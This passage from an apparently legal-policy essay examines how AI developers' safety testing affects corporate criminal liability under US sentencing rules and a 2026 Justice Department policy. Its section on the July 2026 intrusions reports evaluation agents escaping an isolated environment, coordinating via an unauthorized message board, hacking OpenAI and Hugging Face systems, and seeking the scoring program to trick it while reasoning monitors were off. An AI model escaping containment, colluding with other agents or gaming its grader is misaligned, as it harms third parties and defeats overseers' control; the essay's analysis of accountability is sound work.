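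Six of the 11 had fewer than 50 employees, and none had reported its own crime. Seven also received extra points because managers had taken part in the crime or tolerated it. The court papers didn't describe the programs in enough detail for Grilli and colleagues to explain how the programs had met the standard, so an AI developer can't copy one that worked.

Of the sentenced organizations, 89.6% had no program, so these figures don't show that judges reject good ones. Prosecutors may also have dropped or settled cases against companies with good programs, and those cases don't appear in sentencing data. The sample also doesn't look much like the AI industry, since about 70% of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees. Still, any benefit to a developer with a good program is likely to come mostly before sentencing.

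### What the March 2026 policy rewards

The Justice Department first developed its policy on companies that report their own crimes in a unit that handles foreign bribery, and extended it to the whole Criminal Division in 2018, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement*. On March 10, 2026, it adopted a version for all its criminal prosecutors. As Paul, Weiss explains, the only exception is for certain antitrust cases. The policy has three possible outcomes:

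- No charges. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports the misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits and compensate victims.
- A non-prosecution agreement. Some companies miss the first outcome only because their good-faith report doesn't count as voluntary, or because of aggravating circumstances. Unless those circumstances are especially bad, prosecutors will offer an agreement of less than three years, with no monitor and a penalty 50% to 75% below the low end of the Guidelines range.
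- Whatever prosecutors think appropriate. This covers everyone else. A company that reported nothing but cooperates with the investigation may get a reduction of up to 50%, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

These discounts apply after the culpability score has set the fine range. Suppose the developer in the fraud example reports the lie after the department has heard about it, and cooperates fully. Without an effective program, the low end of its range is $12 million, and it would pay $3 million to $6 million. With an effective program, the low end is $1 million, and it would pay $250,000 to $500,000. In either case, it would also pay its profits.

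Testing can help a company meet the requirements, though it isn't one of them. A report is voluntary only if the department didn't already know about the misconduct, the company had no existing duty to disclose it, no disclosure or government investigation was imminent, and the company came forward reasonably promptly. The company therefore has to find the misconduct before anyone else does.

Testing also matters after the report, since a new attack on a repaired safeguard can show that the repair works.

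A report made only to a state government or a regulator generally doesn't count as voluntary disclosure, so an AI developer that told only California about a safety incident under SB 53 would not qualify. Severe harm is also an aggravating circumstance, so even an excellent testing record would not guarantee the first outcome after a catastrophe.

### Three developers and the same crime

Suppose an engineer at each of three developers uses the company's model to break into a competitor's network, hoping to help the company win a contract. Each break-in causes $20 million in losses, and no manager knew about it. All three companies are guilty under the usual rules, and they all cooperate fully and accept responsibility.

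Company A had its own staff test each model's hacking ability before release, and tested nothing else. The tests were done well, and the latest model scored high. Company A therefore put filters on the version it sold, but let its engineers switch them off without asking anyone. It learned of the break-in from the victim. Company A had identified the danger through its tests, but nobody had checked its controls on staff, which failed.

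Company B ran the same tests and also hired an outside firm, which spent two weeks attacking the filters through the public product and found no serious weakness. The firm may have been competent and fully independent, but it never looked at what engineers could do. Company B also heard about the break-in from the victim. It looks more conscientious than Company A but would probably get about the same credit for this crime. The outside review would be worth much more if the charge were lying to customers about the filters.

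Company C repeats its tests every few months and gives outside auditors access to its logs and staff. Eight months before the break-in, the auditors found that engineers could switch the filters off. Company C then required a second person's approval and logged every request, and the auditors tested the new control. The engineer got around it by lying to the approving colleague. An automatic check of the logs raised an alarm the next morning, and Company C reported the crime to the Justice Department two weeks later, before the victim had noticed anything.

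| | Company A: own tests only | Company B: own tests and a limited outside review | Company C: repeated tests, a deep audit and recorded fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone tested the controls on staff? | No | No | Yes, before and after the repair |
| Who found the crime? | The victim | The victim | The company |
| Likely treatment under the March policy | Prosecutors' discretion, up to 50% off | The same | No charges, unless the harm is too severe |
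| Likely fine range if convicted | $12 million to $24 million | $12 million to $24 million | $1 million to $4 million |

If prosecutors treated $20 million in losses as an aggravating circumstance, Company C could still expect a non-prosecution agreement and a penalty of at most $500,000, plus compensation to the victim. Companies A and B would probably pay at least $6 million.

Company C has a chance of avoiding charges because of the alarm and its prompt report. If the victim had called first, the audit and the repair would still have been good evidence of an effective program, and the fine range would still have been $1 million to $4 million. But if senior managers had read the auditors' finding and left the filters unchanged, Company C would have been worse off than either of the other companies.

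### When test records help the prosecutor

Test records can prove that a company knew about a danger. Suppose a developer tells customers that its model can't help an amateur make a nerve agent. The statement might be careless if nobody at the company had tested the model for this. But if the executive who approved the statement had received a test report a week earlier showing that the model could help, the report would be central evidence in a fraud case.

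A record of an ignored warning can also raise the fine. The loss from a crime can determine the base fine only to the extent that the company caused it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and an ignored written warning makes recklessness easier to prove. If the warning helps show that a senior executive condoned the crime or was willfully ignorant of it, a company with 5,000 or more employees gets five more points on its culpability score and normally loses the three-point reduction for its compliance program. In the $20 million example, that raises the fine range from $8–16 million to $40–80 million.

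Once there has been a warning, declining to test is a bad way for an executive to limit legal risk. The Guidelines treat a person as willfully ignorant if they knew of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate possible unlawful conduct and didn't investigate. An executive who cancels a test because of what it might show could therefore end up in the same position as one who read the result. A company that has had no warning may be better protected by not testing, which is one reason for laws that require it.

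A high capability score is weaker evidence against a company than it may seem, because knowing that a model *can* break into networks is different from knowing that someone is using it to commit a crime. A carmaker similarly knows that some customers will speed. The most damaging records are specific, such as an evaluator's warning about a particular weakness and a manager's refusal to fix it. If the manager had approved the fix and a retest, the records would be some of the company's best evidence.

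### Privilege and the risk to honest testing

Companies sometimes try to keep bad results from prosecutors by involving lawyers. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. If a developer runs an evaluation to decide whether to release a model, it can't make the results privileged just by copying its general counsel on an email about them.

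Having lawyers direct an investigation doesn't always keep the report confidential, even after an incident. After a 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One had a security firm investigate under its lawyers' direction. A federal court ordered the bank to give the firm's report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

OpenAI used lawyers in a similar way after the Hugging Face attack. It worked with outside counsel and experts hired to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike, but it also published a long technical report. The facts in that report are not privileged, though some of the lawyers' own analysis may well be.

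It can also be hard for a company to claim credit for testing while keeping privilege. To convince a prosecutor that its controls worked, a company has to show the test results, and it usually can't disclose the favorable parts of an investigation while withholding the rest as privileged. Sharing a lawyer's advice with an outside evaluator may also end the privilege for that advice. The Justice Department doesn't require companies to give up privilege to cooperate, but it does expect them to provide the relevant facts.

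The simplest solution is to keep routine testing separate from legal investigations. Evaluators write up routine tests as ordinary business records, assuming that a prosecutor may read them one day. When the company needs advice about a possible crime, lawyers run their own investigation. Evaluators then don't have to wonder which of their notes are secret.

Fear of disclosure can still make people less candid. Staff may discuss bad results only by phone, or soften a warning until it no longer sounds like one. Outside investigators feel similar pressure. In a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR acknowledged that it might be giving developers a reason not to invite outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but if an unpaid outsider feels this pressure, an employee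 whose bonus depends on a launch probably feels it more.

The US Environmental Protection Agency rewards candor more directly. Under its policy, a company that finds a violation through an audit or a similar system, promptly reports it and meets several other conditions can avoid the entire punitive part of a civil penalty. If it meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way, that part is reduced by 75%. The March 2026 policy has no such bonus for companies that found the crime by looking for it. Adding one would give developers a reason to audit the parts of the business where they expect to find problems.

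### The July 2026 intrusions

The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case because it happened during a safety test, the kind of work for which a developer would want credit. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models. It had deliberately reduced their safeguards but given them no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

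Many copies of the models were running at once as separate agents. They were meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that scored their answers, so that they could trick it. Many had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

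OpenAI had several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes. The company's technical report gives these dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents going online without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led responders to the same hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
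- On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. It believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). A day later, the agents were online again.
- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own models were probably responsible, told Hugging Face the same day, and told the public on July 21.

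If a prosecutor treated any of this as a crime, they would apply the ECCP's questions about missed opportunities, control testing and root causes to this timeline. They would want to know who had the authority to stop the evaluation on June 27, who approved restarting it on July 7, and why the team that saw the May incident didn't alert the leaders who handled the July one.

OpenAI also needs a good explanation for not running its best monitoring during its most dangerous test. It already used AI to check the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The older monitors might have done worse, since OpenAI has improved its techniques with the benefit of hindsight.

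OpenAI has some facts in its favor. It had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Afterward OpenAI quarantined the main model, paused some training, and made monitoring mandatory for tests of its stronger models that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

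The outside investigation can't settle how much credit OpenAI deserves, because OpenAI agreed only to an investigation of the agents' behavior. Investigators from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they did not examine the effectiveness of safeguards or of OpenAI's planned repairs. They also didn't examine the earlier incidents in training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the May warning.

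According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access that includes running the models and analyzing their training data. A prosecutor would also need someone to interview the staff who made the decisions.

On the public facts, OpenAI would probably get more credit for its response than for the controls it had before July. It would struggle to get the three points at sentencing, because the evaluation kept running after a specific warning and the problem returned soon after a repair. Full protection under the March policy is also doubtful, because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role, and disclosing an incident in a blog post does not count as reporting it to the Justice Department.

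Proving what the company knew could be difficult, because different people knew different things. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what several employees knew to decide what the bank knew. A prosecutor could try to combine what the May team and the June responders knew in the same way. But this would establish only that OpenAI knew of a danger, not that it had the intent hacking law requires.

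### An offense of failing to prevent harm

Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that no existing offense squarely fits what happened in July. A person who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes. But a model isn't a legal person, and a company is normally guilty only through a human being with a guilty mind.

Slabe therefore proposes a new offense, modeled on the British offense of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would have a defense if it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

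Testing would matter far more under this offense than it does now, because a good program would be a complete defense rather than just a reason for leniency. In Slabe's words, a prosecution "would become a trial of the safeguards". In a case like OpenAI's, the jury would weigh the tested environment and the unknown flaws against the June decision and the missing monitors. OpenAI might never face such a trial, though, since the damage was contained and might not reach the threshold.

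Slabe considers two simpler reforms. The first, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, would treat a company's AI as if it were an employee, so that the ordinary rules of corporate guilt applied. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt, and that courts would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful behavior. The second is strict liability, under which a company is liable however careful it was. Slabe accepts this for civil claims and minor regulatory offenses, but thinks that convicting a careful company of a serious crime would weaken the moral force of a conviction and deter useful work.

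If a manager had known that agents were attacking Hugging Face and let them continue in order to get better data, prosecutors could probably use existing law. The gap that the new offense fills is limited to cases in which the company was careless and nobody meant any harm.

The proposal's main weakness is the word "reasonable". Britain's version deals with fraud, which companies have spent decades learning to prevent. AI developers have no settled practice for containing hundreds of cooperating agents, and a jury that has just heard about a disaster may decide that omitting any precaution was unreasonable. Official guidance on precautions, like the British government's, would reduce this problem if officials kept it up to date.

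Some lawyers would also object to making the defendant prove its innocence. Slabe describes the offense as essentially negligence with the burden of proof reversed. The Supreme Court has let legislatures put the burden of some defenses on the accused, but a company could argue that negligence is the core of this crime and that the government should have to prove it. The practical counterargument is that the company has the logs, the test results and the staff who can explain them.

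Because the company would need records to prove its care, its lawyers would also have less reason to discourage evaluators from writing things down.

### Trading oversight for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes rewarding good practice before anything goes wrong. The government would authorize private bodies to certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for harm) over what customers do with their models.

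A developer would know in advance what it stood to gain, without guessing how a prosecutor might use discretion after a disaster. Ball also suggests overseeing the whole company, including its internal processes and the models it uses only in-house, because individual models change too often to be a good basis for rules. Such oversight is much more like a compliance program review than testing a single model is.

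The two proposals cover different harms. If a customer used a certified developer's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could not sue the developer under Ball's plan, though prosecutors could still charge the developer if they had a suitable offense. If the developer's own agents broke into another company during a test, the certificate would give no protection because no customer would be involved, so Hugging Face could still have sued a certified OpenAI. The offense Slabe proposes would cover both situations.

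Ball's plan might leave victims with a claim against a criminal nobody can find. It also depends heavily on honest certifiers. Ball wants several to compete, and includes safeguards to keep them from lowering their standards to win business. But developers could still pick lenient certifiers, as Gujarat's factories did with their pollution auditors. Assigning certifiers at random would prevent this, but it would also remove some of the competition that Ball wants.

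A legislature could adopt both ideas and let a certified developer use its certificate as evidence of reasonable precautions. The certificate shouldn't be conclusive, because a developer might pass its review and later ignore a serious warning.
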